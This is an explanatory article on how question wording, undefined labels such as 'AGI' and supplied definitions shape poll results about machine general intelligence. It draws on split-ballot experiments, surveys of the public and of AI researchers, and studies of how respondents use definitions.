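# How question wording and supplied definitions change poll answers about machine general intelligence

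## How a survey question produces an answer, and how wording effects are measured

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI with broad abilities comparable to a human's. Researchers have not agreed on an exact definition, but polling companies and academics still ask the public and AI specialists whether AGI already exists, or when it will, and get very different answers. The answers vary partly because respondents disagree, and partly because the questions differ in what they call AGI, whether and how they define it, whether they mention a particular system, and which answers they offer.

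Two surveys from 2023 are hard to reconcile at first sight. In March, 28% of the 2,052 US adults in an online poll by Public First (2023) said that someone had already developed an AI "as smart as a human". That autumn, AI researchers put a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) at 2047, as Grace, Stewart and colleagues reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). If both figures measured one thing, more than a quarter of Americans believed they already had something that specialists thought a coin-flip for 24 years later. But the surveys differed in at least four ways:

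- Public First questioned a cross-section of US adults. Grace and colleagues questioned people who had published in one of six leading AI venues in the previous year.
- The label, meaning the name a question gives to the thing it is about, was AI "as smart as a human" in one survey and HLMI in the other. Neither was "AGI". Dupont, Wride and colleagues (2023), in *What does the public think about AI?*, brought that term in when they wrote up Public First's results.
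- Public First left respondents to decide what "smart" means. Grace and colleagues supplied a definition: HLMI exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- Public First offered "already happened", ranges of years, "never" and "don't know". The researchers gave years or probabilities of their own. So 28% is a share of people, while 2047 is the year in which an average of many individual forecasts reaches even odds.

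Any of these could change the result on its own, so researchers have to isolate each one to measure the effect of wording.

### Four steps from question to answer

The usual account of how people answer survey questions comes from *The Psychology of Survey Response* (2000), by Roger Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski. Effortmark's *Book review*, on a website about survey and form design, lists the four components as comprehension, retrieval, judgement and response. Wording can affect all four, even in a question as short as "Does AGI exist, yes or no?"

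Comprehension includes linking the key terms of the question to concepts the respondent already has. Someone who has never met the term "AGI" has nothing to link it to, but may well answer anyway. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, who ran a long series of wording experiments in the 1970s, asked Americans about a real but obscure bill. According to Effortmark's *Book review* (2011) of their book, they concluded that around 30% of the public will give an opinion on a proposed law they know nothing about if the question has no explicit "don't know" option. Such people make "an educated (though often wrong) guess" and then answer sensibly about what they have imagined. Respondents can also misread familiar words. The reviewer recalls a 2011 British survey in which respondents were enthusiastic about "free schools", a term for a way of governing schools that has nothing to do with fees. The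 everyday words "general" and "intelligence" could be misread too. One remedy is to explain the term in the question, as Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2304010* (2023) did when it asked US adults how much they had heard about AGI.

Retrieval is the search for relevant material in memory. One respondent might think of a chatbot that wrote a decent letter that morning, and another of a robot from a film. A question that names a system gives everyone the same cue, and earlier questions also provide cues. In Public First's tables, the question about AI "as smart as a human" comes right after one about a chatbot that claims to be conscious and asks for its freedom. If respondents saw the questions in that order, they had just pictured a very human machine, but nobody tested whether this raised the 28%.

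At the judgement step, the respondent combines what has come to mind into an overall view. The question's wording determines how much each consideration counts. If the question asks whether machines can do "every task", one task they cannot do is enough for a no, but if it asks whether they are "as smart as a human", a respondent can let excellent chess and passable essays outweigh a failure to fold laundry.

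In the response step, the respondent fits that view to the answers offered. A person whose opinion is "in some respects" has to pick yes or no if those are the only choices. Schuman and Presser asked whether courts dealt too harshly or not harshly enough with criminals, and 6.8% answered "don't know"; when the question also offered not having enough information as an answer, 29.0% chose it. Respondents may also edit their answers, for instance to avoid looking ignorant or gullible.

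The four steps classify sources of error, and people do not necessarily follow them in order, or at all. Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, judged that the model still generates useful research but needs two supplements. One is satisficing, the idea that respondents save effort by settling for an answer that is merely good enough. The other treats the survey as a conversation, in which people infer what the questioner wants. Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski describe an experiment in which people rated their happiness and their satisfaction with life more alike when the two questions were in separate questionnaires than when they were side by side, because people who saw them together inferred that the questioner wanted different information from each. A pollster who asks about "human-level AI" and then immediately about "AGI" may well lead respondents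 to make the same inference.

### Splitting the sample

To measure the effect of wording, pollsters randomly divide the sample into groups and give each group a different version of the question, keeping everything else the same. Survey researchers call this a split-ballot experiment. Random assignment should give the groups the same mix of ages, opinions and knowledge, apart from some chance variation. If the groups' answers differ by more than that variation can explain, the wording caused the difference, rather than the choice of people or the date, and the difference is called a wording effect.

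The classic case dates from 1940. Elmo Roper asked some Americans whether the United States should "forbid" public speeches against democracy, and others whether it should "allow" them. Donald Rugg published the experiment in 1941. As Effortmark gives the results, 54% would forbid the speeches and only 25% would allow them, which leaves 75% who would not. Forbidding a speech and not allowing it are the same policy, yet support for that policy differed by 21 points. (The 75% is simply 100 minus 25. If the 25% counts people without an opinion in its base, the true gap is smaller.)

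Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in 1974 and twice in 1976. By then, nearly 80% opposed forbidding the speeches, and about 55% would allow them. Opinion had changed a lot, but the gap between the two wordings remained. Most of the studies in their data archive, *Experiments in Question Wording, Form, and Context in Attitude Surveys, 1971-1980*, used random samples of households. Random sampling determines which population a result applies to, while random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference in answers to the wording. A split-ballot experiment on internet volunteers can therefore show that wording matters, though perhaps not how much it matters in the country as a whole.

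Rugg thought that "forbid" made the threat to civil liberties more apparent, according to Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*. Hippler and Schwarz (1986), in *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, ran four experiments with 1,008 German adults and pointed to indifferent people, who want neither to forbid a thing nor to endorse it and so say no to both questions. Holleman (1999) asked which step of answering produces the effect. The two verbs might call up different attitudes, or people might translate the same attitude into answers differently. Holleman (2006), in *The Meanings of 'Yes' and 'No'*, used ten further experiments to examine what respondents take the answers to mean. She argued that the attitudes are similar and that the effect arises at the response step, partly because "yes, forbid" sounds extreme and partly because answers to "allow" questions have vaguer meanings. Chessa and Holleman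 (2007), in *Answering attitudinal questions*, modelled the effect as a higher threshold for answering "forbid" questions and found that its size depends on the respondent and the issue.

Not every wording change has this effect. Schuman and Presser found a similar gap for cigarette advertising on television, but none when they swapped "abortion" for "ending a pregnancy". Culture may also matter. *Lack of replication or generalization?* (Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues, 2022) uses cultural values to explain a question wording effect. An effect found with one pair of labels in one country is therefore weak evidence for how another pair will work elsewhere, so the new pair has to be tested there.

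Some pollsters do this routinely. When AP-NORC (2023), a polling partnership of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked whether the country was heading in the right direction, it read the answers in reverse order to half its respondents. It then published one combined figure, which helps to even out an effect of answer order but does not show how large the effect was. Grace and colleagues gave different versions of many questions to random subsets of AI researchers and reported differences between them, so their survey is one of the more useful ones for studying wording.

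### Comparing two separate polls

Without random assignment, a difference between two polls could come from the wording or from anything else that changed. In the forbid/allow example, if the 1940 poll had used only "forbid" and a poll in the 1970s only "allow", opposition to the speeches would seem to have fallen from 54% to about 45%. With either wording held constant, it fell by 30 points or more, so even an oddly worded question can track a trend if the wording stays the same.

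Question order can also change answers, even when the wording is identical. In a 1948 experiment, which Schuman and Presser later repeated, Americans were much more willing to admit Communist reporters to the United States if they had first been asked whether a Communist country should admit American reporters. Two polls with the same AGI question may therefore not be comparable if one places it at the start of the interview and the other places it after twenty questions about killer drones and lost jobs.

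The organisation running a poll may also affect its results. Smith, of the National Opinion Research Center, reported that Harris polls and the General Social Survey gave very different levels and diverging trends on a number of questions about confidence. He wanted to hold wording and date constant before attributing such gaps to the organisation. Likewise, attributing a gap to wording requires holding the organisation and date constant.

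Pollsters weight responses, counting some respondents more than others so that the sample resembles the population. The result depends on which characteristics they match, and these can be unclear even within a single poll. For one poll, Public First's tables list age and gender, race, education and state, while Dupont and colleagues list age and gender, region and "social grade", a British classification by occupation.

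Differences between experts' and the public's answers are also hard to interpret. *Measurement*, a paper on ageing and self-reports, notes that a difference between age groups can reflect a true difference in attitudes, a difference in how the groups answer questions, or an unknown mixture. The same applies to AI researchers and laypeople. A researcher who reads "every task" literally and a layperson who takes it to mean "most things" could hold the same view of the technology but give dates decades apart.

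### How large a difference has to be

Random halves of a sample never match exactly, so a split-ballot experiment needs a threshold. Suppose a pollster divides 1,000 people into two groups of 500, and about half of each group says yes. The standard error of one group's percentage, a measure of how far it strays from the true value by the luck of the draw, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 0.0224, or 2.2 percentage points.

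A difference between the groups contains the luck of both. Their variances (the squares of the standard errors) add up:

√(0.0224² + 0.0224²) ≈ 0.0316, or 3.2 points.

If the wording made no difference, 95% of such experiments would show a gap of at most 1.96 standard errors, or about 6.2 points (1.96 × 3.16). A result of 50% against 55% is therefore compatible with no wording effect, while 50% against 57% is hard to attribute to chance. The ordinary margin of error for all 1,000 people is ±3.1 points, only half this threshold, so it is too small to use for the comparison. For answers near 10%, the threshold falls to about 3.7 points.

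An experiment of this size will also miss many real effects. If the true effect were exactly 6.2 points, about half of all repetitions would fall short of the threshold. The true effect has to be nearly 9 points for four out of five repetitions to detect it. A null result from two groups of 500 therefore does not rule out a wording effect of several points. Lowering the threshold to 3 points takes more than 2,100 people in each group.

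Polls are usually less precise than this formula implies, because weighting and some sampling methods reduce precision. AP-NORC reports a margin of ±4.0 points for its 1,081 adults, where the formula gives ±3.0, and YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports ±3.9 for 1,073. AP-NORC's sample is therefore about as precise as a simple random sample of 600. With the same loss of precision, the threshold for two groups of 500 rises above 8 points. Morning Consult also weighted its data, but its margin of ±2 points for 2,203 adults matches the simple formula, so it is probably too narrow.

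### The same information, or a different subject

Random assignment establishes that the wording caused a difference. Whether the difference is a fault is another matter.

Questions using "forbid" and "not allow" are equivalent, so a gap between their answers is a framing effect, which respondents who understood both questions and answered consistently would not produce. A change of definition, however, can justify a different answer. If one definition requires everything that another does and something more, any system that meets the stricter definition also meets the looser one. The stricter milestone therefore cannot come first, and its probability by any given year cannot be higher. People who give it a later date are right about the direction of the difference, but logic doesn't determine the size, so their date can still be too late.

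Polls can also use the same label for different things. AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey of AI researchers, also lists a poll of the US public about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). The public poll defined HLMI as the ability to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human, and the median respondent gave it a 54% chance of arriving by 2028. The researchers' survey used a stricter definition, under which machines must do every task and do it more cheaply as well. Because the definitions differ, the same person could reasonably give a different forecast for each.

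Other pairs are harder to classify. Grace and colleagues also asked about "full automation of labor", the point when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and got dates more than sixty years later than for HLMI. They would call the gap a framing effect "insofar as" the two terms refer to the same event, and they acknowledge that the relationship between tasks and occupations is debatable. Labels without definitions are even harder to classify. Questions about "AGI" and "human-level AI" are equivalent only if respondents take the two terms to mean the same thing, and a yes or a date does not show how respondents understood them.

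## Asking about “AGI”, “human-level AI” or “superintelligence” without a definition

Respondents who see a label without a definition have to work out its meaning from the words. The word "general" distinguishes "artificial general intelligence" from ordinary AI and suggests one system that can do many kinds of things. "Human-level" suggests a comparison with people, and "superintelligence" suggests a machine that is better than them.

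Of the three terms, "AGI" is the easiest to regard as already achieved, because "general" suggests only breadth. In 2023 anyone with an internet connection could watch one chatbot write a poem, explain a tax rule and correct a computer program. A respondent can call that general without judging how good the results were. Calling the chatbot human-level means comparing it with people, so bad tax advice counts against it, as does everything people can do and it can't, such as loading a dishwasher. A superintelligence would have to outperform people, perhaps even the best of them. Specialists usually take AGI to mean roughly human-level ability too, but a newcomer could not guess that from the name.

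Not everyone will rank the labels this way. Some people may apply "human-level" or "super" to a single skill. In March 2023, 54% of US adults believed that AI could play chess at a human level, according to Dupont and colleagues. Someone thinking of chess could reasonably answer that superintelligence arrived decades ago. Others may hear "general" as in "general information" and take AGI to mean ordinary AI. They would also give AGI an early date, but without having considered the breadth of its abilities.

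### The AIMS forecasts

One survey of US adults used all three labels. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports on the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute has run since 2021. For a supplementary wave between May and July 2023, the researchers put 111 questions to 1,099 adults from online panels. They matched the sample to census figures for age, gender, race, income and education, excluded people who failed an attention check, and weighted the answers. The margin of error was about ±3 points.

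The forecasting questions began "If you had to guess, how many years from now do you think that" and then named the first AGI, human-level AI or artificial superintelligence. Respondents could enter a number or answer that it already existed or would never exist, but they could not answer "not sure". Among those who did not choose "never", the median was two years for AGI and five years each for human-level AI and superintelligence.

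Respondents got no explanation of any of the three terms. The Sentience Institute says it relied on the public's own understanding of them to create a baseline for later surveys. In this wave, the researchers defined only "robots/AIs" and "large language models".

Even so, respondents had already seen a definition of "robots/AIs" at the start, which describes these as "intelligent entities built by humans" and gives "computer programs that solve problems" as an example. Someone who accepts that description already accepts that such programs are artificial and intelligent, and only has to decide whether they are general. Another item may have had the opposite effect. It proposed a ban on "artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans", so anyone who read it before making a forecast had just seen AGI described as superhuman. Anthis and colleagues randomised the order of sections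 where they could, which may have spread these influences across the sample but would not have removed them.

The three medians come from the same sample and period, so differences in respondents or timing cannot explain why the median for AGI was earlier. But each respondent saw all three labels, unlike in a split-ballot experiment, and some may have varied their answers only because they assumed the researchers wanted them to.

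### Why AGI came out first

The Sentience Institute concludes that the median US adult expects AI "to first become general in its capabilities" and to reach human-level and superhuman ability shortly afterwards. This order fits what the terms suggest, but the conclusion depends on respondents having told the terms apart, and three medians are weak evidence that they did.

People who guess a number of years favour round numbers. Many say two or five and hardly anyone says three and a half, so a median can jump by years when very few people change their answers. The invented figures below illustrate this with 100 people's answers to two questions.

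| Answer | AGI | Human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Already exists | 20 | 20 |
| 1 year | 15 | 15 |
| 2 years | 16 | 13 |
| 5 years | 20 | 23 |
| 10 years or more | 29 | 29 |
| **Median** | **2 years** | **5 years** |

Ninety-seven of these people could have given identical answers to both questions, and the median would still have shifted because the other three changed their answers from two years to five. The real medians are therefore compatible with most of the public treating "AGI" and "human-level AI" as the same thing.

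The medians also leave out people who answered "never". If 20 people in 100 answer "never", the median is the midpoint of the other 80, or roughly the 40th-earliest answer, rather than the 50th. If more people answered "never" for superintelligence than for human-level AI, leaving them out would have made the superintelligence median earlier and might have hidden a real difference between the two. This possibility counts in the Sentience Institute's favour, because a public that read the labels carefully would presumably put superintelligence last.

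A better test would count how many respondents gave AGI an earlier date than human-level AI, how many gave it a later one, and how many gave the same date for both. Anthis and colleagues published their data, so this count is possible. If most respondents gave AGI the earlier date, the Sentience Institute is right about what the public expects. If most gave the same date for both, the medians reflect the views of a small minority.

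Another possible explanation is that many respondents had probably never seen the term "AGI", and the format gave them no way to say so. Public First's US poll from the same spring did offer "don't know", and 17% chose it when asked about an AI "as smart as a human", including a quarter of those aged 65 and over, even though the question used only everyday words. An abbreviation from computer science would surely have puzzled more people, and as the invented figures show, three people in a hundred can be enough to move the median.

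Unfamiliarity with the term "AGI" would not by itself make people guess early, because they could as easily have assumed that an unknown technical term meant something remote. It would explain the two-year median only if a fair number of people took "AGI" to mean a variant of the AI they already knew from the news. That seems plausible, but nobody has tested it on these respondents.

Other polls suggest that knowledge was limited, but they did not measure it for this label. In the 2024 edition of their US report, Dupont and colleagues found that only 32% of Americans were confident they could explain how modern AI models work, and that 44% had not known that leading AI laboratories were trying to create a superintelligence. Morning Consult's question about AGI does not measure knowledge of the label either, because it included an explanation that let respondents recognise the idea without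 having met the name.

Self-reported familiarity is also unreliable. Public First asked respondents how familiar they were with AI, cryptocurrency, neural nets and "Panagosha", which is apparently a word invented to catch people who claim to know things they don't. A pollster could include a made-up term like this to see whether people who claim to know it give different dates for AGI.

Finally, respondents may not have distinguished the labels, and the tie between human-level AI and superintelligence is the best evidence for this. A machine far better than people cannot come before one that equals them, and most people would expect some delay between the two. Some AI theorists expect a very short delay, because a machine as able as its designers could quickly improve itself, but the typical panel member is unlikely to have had this in mind. A separate AIMS sample in the same year also gave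 a median of five years for sentient AI. Respondents may have used "five years" to mean "fairly soon" for anything that sounded advanced.

People can tell levels apart when the question makes them explicit. In 2024, Dupont and colleagues asked about an AI as smart as a human, then about one at least ten times beyond that level. Far fewer people thought the more advanced AI already existed, and somewhat more thought it never would. The comparison with AIMS is loose because AIMS surveyed different people a year earlier. But it suggests that the AIMS tie is partly due to the undefined labels, and not only to a belief that superintelligence will follow immediately.

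Most likely, many respondents answered all three questions in much the same way, while a minority gave an earlier date for AGI. Some of that minority may have thought about breadth and others may have mistaken AGI for ordinary AI, but the medians would look the same in either case.

The Sentience Institute itself warns that framing and terminology shape the answers. Its example is Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events under written rules for deciding what counts. In December 2023, the Metaculus forecast was August 2032 for AGI, 2026 for "weak" AGI, and about two years after weak AGI for superintelligence. Taken literally, these forecasts put superintelligence about four years before AGI, which hardly anyone believes. The strange order came from the written rules behind the labels. AIMS had no such rules, so respondents applied their own, which are unknown.

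### When the report uses a different label from the question

Public First's polls are easy to misread, because "AGI" appears in the reports but not in the question. Dupont and colleagues wrote that Americans on average expected "a human level artificial general intelligence (AGI)" between 2023 and 2029. In full, Public First had asked when an AI, "either a computer program or a robot", was "likely to be first developed that is as smart as a human", and respondents chose from these answers:

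| Answer | Share of US adults, March 2023 |
|---|---|
| Already happened | 28% |
| 2023–2029 | 14% |
| 2030–2039 | 14% |
| 2040–2049 | 7% |
| 2050 or later (five separate ranges) | 10% |
| Never | 9% |
| Don't know | 17% |

The AIMS result suggests that the substitution matters, because respondents gave earlier dates for "AGI" than for "human-level AI". The Public First figures can be roughly compared with the AIMS ones by excluding "never" and "don't know" answers and finding the median. This leaves 73% of the sample, half of which is 36.5%. The 28% who answered "already" account for all but 8.5 points of that half, and the rest must come from the 14% who chose 2023–2029. If those people's expectations were spread evenly over the period, the median falls about four years after the poll. That is close to the five years that AIMS respondents gave for human-level AI, and twice their figure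 for AGI. The calculation is rough and the formats differ, but it gives no reason to treat "as smart as a human" as a synonym for "AGI".

The headline range also depends on a narrow margin. If "never" counts as the latest possible answer and only "don't know" is excluded, 83% of answers remain, and half of that is 41.5%. "Already" and 2023–2029 together make up 42%, so the median falls in the 2020s by half a point, and rounding could have put it in the 2030s.

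The word "smart" also led respondents to consider qualities that specialists leave out of their definitions of AGI. When Public First asked what an AI would have to do to be as smart as a human, and let respondents pick several answers, 47% chose holding a conversation, 45% feeling emotions, 43% creativity and 40% discovering a new scientific idea. Chatbots could already hold conversations in March 2023, so "already happened" was a reasonable answer for people who cared mainly about that, but not for people who required emotions, however capable the software became.

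Another question in the same poll shows how much the answer depended on phrasing. Public First listed ten animals, from goldfish to monkey, along with a human baby and a human adult, and asked which came closest to the intelligence of the most advanced AI. Human adult got 29%, almost exactly the share who had said that an AI as smart as a human already existed. It would be natural to assume that these were the same people. The breakdown by group makes that impossible:

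| Group | AI as smart as a human already exists | Most advanced AI is closest to a human adult |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 24% | 34% |
| Women | 32% | 24% |
| Graduates | 23% | 33% |
| Non-graduates | 30% | 27% |

Women were 8 points more likely than men to say that such an AI existed, and 10 points less likely to match today's best AI with a human adult. Chance alone could explain a difference of only about 4 points in either case. More women answered "don't know", but that doesn't fully explain the differences. Among people who gave a definite answer, 41% of women and 28% of men said "already", while 38% of women and 44% of men chose the human adult. Many people must have said yes to one version of the idea and not to the other, even though the two questions seem to measure one belief and produced the same national figure. Some may have thought of a secret or experimental machine when asked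 what anyone had ever developed, and of ChatGPT when asked about the most advanced AI today.

In the UK edition of their report, Dupont and colleagues found that 21% of 2,003 adults thought human-level AGI already existed, and the median answer was in the 2030s. The US figure was 28%, and the 7-point gap is well beyond the roughly 2.6 points that chance allows for samples of this size. The gap reflects a difference between British and American opinion only if both samples had the same question and options, but the report gives the result under the heading of AGI without quoting the question. The US report is also inconsistent, giving 28% in its summary but 21% in its main text, in a sentence identical to the British one. The tables that Murphy (2023) released for both countries in *New Polling on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* support 28% for the United States.

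A year later Dupont and colleagues did print the question, and it had the same wording. Again, 28% of Americans said that it had already happened, and 55% expected it by the end of the 2030s, compared with 56% the year before. Over the same year, the share who had used ChatGPT several times rose from 20% to 35%. Because the wording stayed the same, the two years can be compared fairly, and the results suggest that another year's experience of chatbots did little to change the overall answer. Nobody asked respondents whether "AGI" had arrived, so the results don't show what Americans thought about that.

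The 2025 poll is harder to interpret. Public First discussed it with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think-tank, at the foundation's May event *How Americans Feel About AI and Why It Matters for Policy* (2025). In the slides, Dupont and colleagues put the share of Americans who expected AGI before 2030 at a little over 21%. The same team had twice used "AGI" as a label for a question about an AI as smart as a human, so the term's appearance on a slide is not good evidence that respondents saw it. It is also unclear whether the 21% includes people who thought that AGI already existed. In 2023, 14% chose a date before 2030, or 42% with the "already" group added. Expectations of early AGI therefore rose by half in two years if the 21% excludes that group, but fell by half if it includes them. Without the question and the full set of answers, the 21% cannot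 support a trend in either direction.

### A controlled test from another field

A climate survey experiment shows that a label can change poll answers. In *"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?* (2011), Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz asked 2,267 US adults whether "global warming" or "climate change" was really happening, choosing the term at random for each person. Among Republicans, 44.0% thought that "global warming" was real, but 60.2% thought that "climate change" was. Among Democrats, the figures were 86.9% and 86.4%. The gap between the parties was therefore 42.9 points with "global warming" and 26.2 with "climate change".

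A pollster who looked only at Democrats would have concluded that the label made no difference. Labels for AGI might likewise affect people who have never used a chatbot but not daily users, or the reverse. An average for the whole population can hide such differences between groups.

The parallel has limits. Besides using different names, one climate question described the world's temperature as "going up" and the other as "changing". A Republican who believed that temperatures rise and fall naturally could consistently reject the first and accept the second, so the experiment did not completely isolate the effect of the label. Both climate terms also had years of political use behind them. Schuldt and colleagues found that conservative think-tanks preferred "global warming" on their websites and liberal ones preferred "climate change". Most Americans in 2023 had no such history with "AGI".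 The climate question was also about something scientists had already measured, whereas AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence can refer to different achievements, so it may be sensible to answer questions about them differently.

The design can be reused more easily than the numbers. With a sample the size of the AIMS supplement, about 366 randomly chosen people would see each label, and nobody would see more than one. If around 30% of each group answered "already exists", chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 6.6 points between two labels. An effect as large as the one among Republicans would be clear, but one of 3 or 4 points would usually be missed. Asking people afterwards what they took the label to mean would help separate those who thought about breadth from those who took it to mean just "AI".

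## Supplying a definition

A pollster can tell respondents what "AGI" means before asking the question, instead of asking them afterwards what they took it to mean. The main argument for this is that people with different meanings in mind are answering different questions, and a single percentage combines their answers.

Suppose everyone in a sample agrees about what today's systems can and can't do. Four in ten take "AGI" to mean software that handles many kinds of task, and say that it exists. The rest take it to mean software that handles every task, and say that it doesn't. The pollster reports that the public is split 40 to 60 on whether AGI exists, although the respondents disagree only about what the term means.

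In a real sample, people will disagree about the machines as well. Call the share who use the looser meaning p, the share of those people who say yes a, and the share of everyone else who say yes b. Then

share saying yes = p × a + (1 − p) × b.

If a is 70%, b is 10% and p is 40%, the poll shows 34%. If a year of news coverage then raises p to 60%, the next poll shows 46%, which looks like a surge of belief in AGI even though nobody has changed their mind about any machine. The pollster sees only the total and can't work out which of the three numbers moved. If everyone read and accepted a supplied definition, they would all be using the same meaning, and any remaining disagreement would be about AI.

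One objection to supplying a definition is that respondents may skip it, or may read it and still use the meaning they already had. Another is that if they do accept it, the pollster's choice of definition may determine their answer.

### What people have in mind beforehand

In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults what technology comes to mind when they first think of AI. *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) reports that 29% mentioned chatbots, in general or by brand. Robots or science fiction (including *The Terminator*) were mentioned by 8%, images and videos by 7%, and generative AI or large language models by 6%. Fewer mentioned the internet or technology in general (4%) or search engines (3%), and 4% expressed a dislike of AI. These broad categories add up to 61%, leaving out nearly four in ten people.

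The first thing people associate with AI doesn't show how they define it. Someone who thinks of ChatGPT first may know that a satnav also uses AI. Pew also asked about "AI", not "AGI". But respondents who have never met the term "AGI" have to work out its meaning from "AI", and it could matter a good deal whether they start from ChatGPT, a working product they can judge, or from the Terminator, which doesn't exist.

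For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, Second Raven asked 500 US adults in October 2025 whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and 50% agreed while 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked what they had been picturing when they answered. Most had thought of tools like ChatGPT or Gemini, but others had thought of virtual assistants, fitness trackers, medical tools or something futuristic.

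Second Raven found a bigger difference in answers depending on which effects people had considered. Of those who considered only effects on individuals, 62% agreed and 10% disagreed. Of the 36% who also considered society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed. The company concludes that what respondents were thinking about "entirely" determined the outcome, but its design can't establish this. Respondents were interviewed after they answered, so those who already disliked AI may have cited job losses to justify their answers. Second Raven also self-published the study, which argues for the kind of interview it used.

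If the pattern is real, though, a definition of AI would have solved only part of the problem. People would have known which products to think about, but not which effects to count. Likewise, two people who accept the same definition of AGI may still disagree over whether an impressive laboratory demonstration meets it.

### Opinions about a law that never existed

People who have never encountered the term "AGI" may answer anyway, as Schuman and Presser's respondents did about an obscure but real bill. Around 1980, the political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues asked Americans whether the nonexistent Public Affairs Act of 1975 should be repealed. A third gave an opinion, according to *Vanity Fair* (2019), a University of Cincinnati news item that retells the story. The Huffington Post reports a range of 20% to 40% across Bishop's surveys on fictitious or otherwise unknown laws.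 When people were first explicitly offered the chance to say they had no opinion, the share fell to around one in ten.

YouGov later repeated the question in Britain. Jones reports in *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?* that 9% supported repeal and 9% opposed it, and that men were twice as likely as women to offer an opinion.

Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, argue that even when answers split evenly like that, people are working out what the question probably means and answering that, rather than choosing at random. In their British study, people who said they were interested in politics were more likely to evaluate non-existent policies, and people who knew more about politics were less likely to. The Huffington Post's own repeat with YouGov supports their argument. Republicans relied on the one thing in the question they recognised, the president's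 position, and were over ten times as likely as Democrats to disagree with him about the imaginary Act.

The same may happen with AGI. If interest affects who answers more than knowledge does, the people who answer could be the enthusiasts, and excluding the "don't know" answers would not leave a well-informed group.

The parallel is imperfect because AGI is a real term and some respondents know it. The USA Patriot Act is a closer match because it is a real counter-terrorism law that few Americans knew in any detail. *Measuring Opinions vs. Non-Opinions* reports several experiments on the Act in which answers varied greatly with the wording, the content and the response options. It attributes this to uninformed people searching the question for cues.

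The case for supplying a definition is somewhat weaker when respondents knew nothing about AGI before the poll, because the definition is all they know about it and they form their opinion on the spot. But leaving the definition out doesn't make their opinion more genuine, since they then take cues from the abbreviation or the topic of the previous question. A definition at least lets readers of the poll see what the cue was.

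### Explaining the term in conversation

In a laboratory experiment published in 1997, Michael Schober and Frederick Conrad measured how much explaining a survey's definitions can help people answer correctly. The 43 participants answered questions from US government surveys by telephone. They answered for fictional people described in short scenarios, so the experimenters knew the right answers. Some interviewers had to read the questions as written and leave the interpretation to the respondent. Others could explain the official definitions in their own words, whether or not anyone asked.

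When the scenario clearly fitted the question, nearly all answers were right with either kind of interviewer. In awkward cases, respondents were right 28% of the time with the scripted interviewers and 87% with the freer ones. In one such case, the question was about buying household furniture and the person in the scenario had bought a floor lamp, which the official definition excludes. The freer interviews took about three times as long.

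Whether existing AI counts as "AGI" is about as unclear as whether a floor lamp counts as "furniture". Existing AI can draft a contract but can't clean a kitchen, and respondents have to decide whether that qualifies. Explaining the term could therefore change the results of AGI polls a lot. But in this experiment, answers counted as accurate when they agreed with definitions that government statisticians had already written. AGI has no official definition, so a pollster would have to choose one, and accuracy would mean agreement with that choice.

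Most AGI polls also take place online, without an interviewer. Software like Second Raven's could answer respondents' questions about the term, but it would have to keep to a fixed definition, or respondents would again interpret the term differently.

### Getting people to read it

Online pollsters usually have to rely on written definitions. Conrad, Mick Couper, Tourangeau and Andy Peytchev reported in 2006 that people in web surveys rarely requested definitions. Respondents did so more often for technical terms and when it took fewer clicks, and they looked at definitions more when they only had to move the mouse over the term. In 2010, Peytchev and the same colleagues again found that people use a definition more when it takes less effort to reach.

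This suggests that hiding a definition behind a link would be worse for some labels than for others. "AGI" looks technical, so a puzzled respondent knows to look for a definition, but people who misread "human-level AI" don't notice that they need one because the words are ordinary.

Cleo Redline compared ways of clarifying web-survey questions in 2013 and found that instructions worked better before a question than after it. By the time people reach a note underneath, they may already have settled on an answer. Splitting the question into several narrower ones worked better still. A pollster could therefore ask about each part of a definition separately instead of asking respondents to apply the whole definition themselves.

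### The CSET experiment

Aiken (2021), in *Classifying AI Systems*, reports a similar experiment in which members of the public used definitions to classify AI systems. Her employer, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), wanted a scheme that officials could use to decide which systems need watching.

In September 2020, CSET recruited 182 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that offers small paid tasks. They had to live in the United States, have at least a high-school education and hold the site's "Masters" qualification. They read definitions of an AI system, of autonomy and of impact, and then short descriptions of five systems drawn at random from 15, such as a tool that scanned luggage for weapons and another that answered questions about a website. Respondents rated each system's autonomy as high, medium, low or none, and its impact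 as high, medium or low.

A random half of them also saw a rubric while they answered. It was a grid with the autonomy levels down the side, the impact levels across the top and a short description in each cell. CSET's questionnaire, also titled *Classifying AI Systems*, included a sentence encouraging this half to use the grid. The other half saw neither the grid nor the sentence.

The experiment tests whether people do better with a summary of the definitions in view than when they have to remember them or turn back to them. It does not compare having a definition with having none, since everyone had already read the full definitions.

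Aiken measured accuracy, the share of ratings that matched those of experts, and consistency. A rating was consistent if at least 65% of respondents gave a system the same level. Each of the 15 systems had two ratings, so up to 30 ratings could be consistent. In this part of the study, every consistent rating was also accurate.

| | Without rubric | With rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 97 | 85 |
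| Individual ratings | 970 | 850 |
| Average accuracy | 43% | at least about 47% |
| Consistent ratings, out of 30 | 5 or 6 | at least 7 |

Some of these figures follow from others that Aiken gives. Each person made ten ratings, so the number of people is the number of ratings divided by ten. She reports that accuracy was significantly higher with the rubric, at the 95% level on a one-tailed test (which looks for a difference in one direction only). With this many ratings, a difference must be at least about 3.8 points to be significant, so accuracy with the rubric was at least about 47%.

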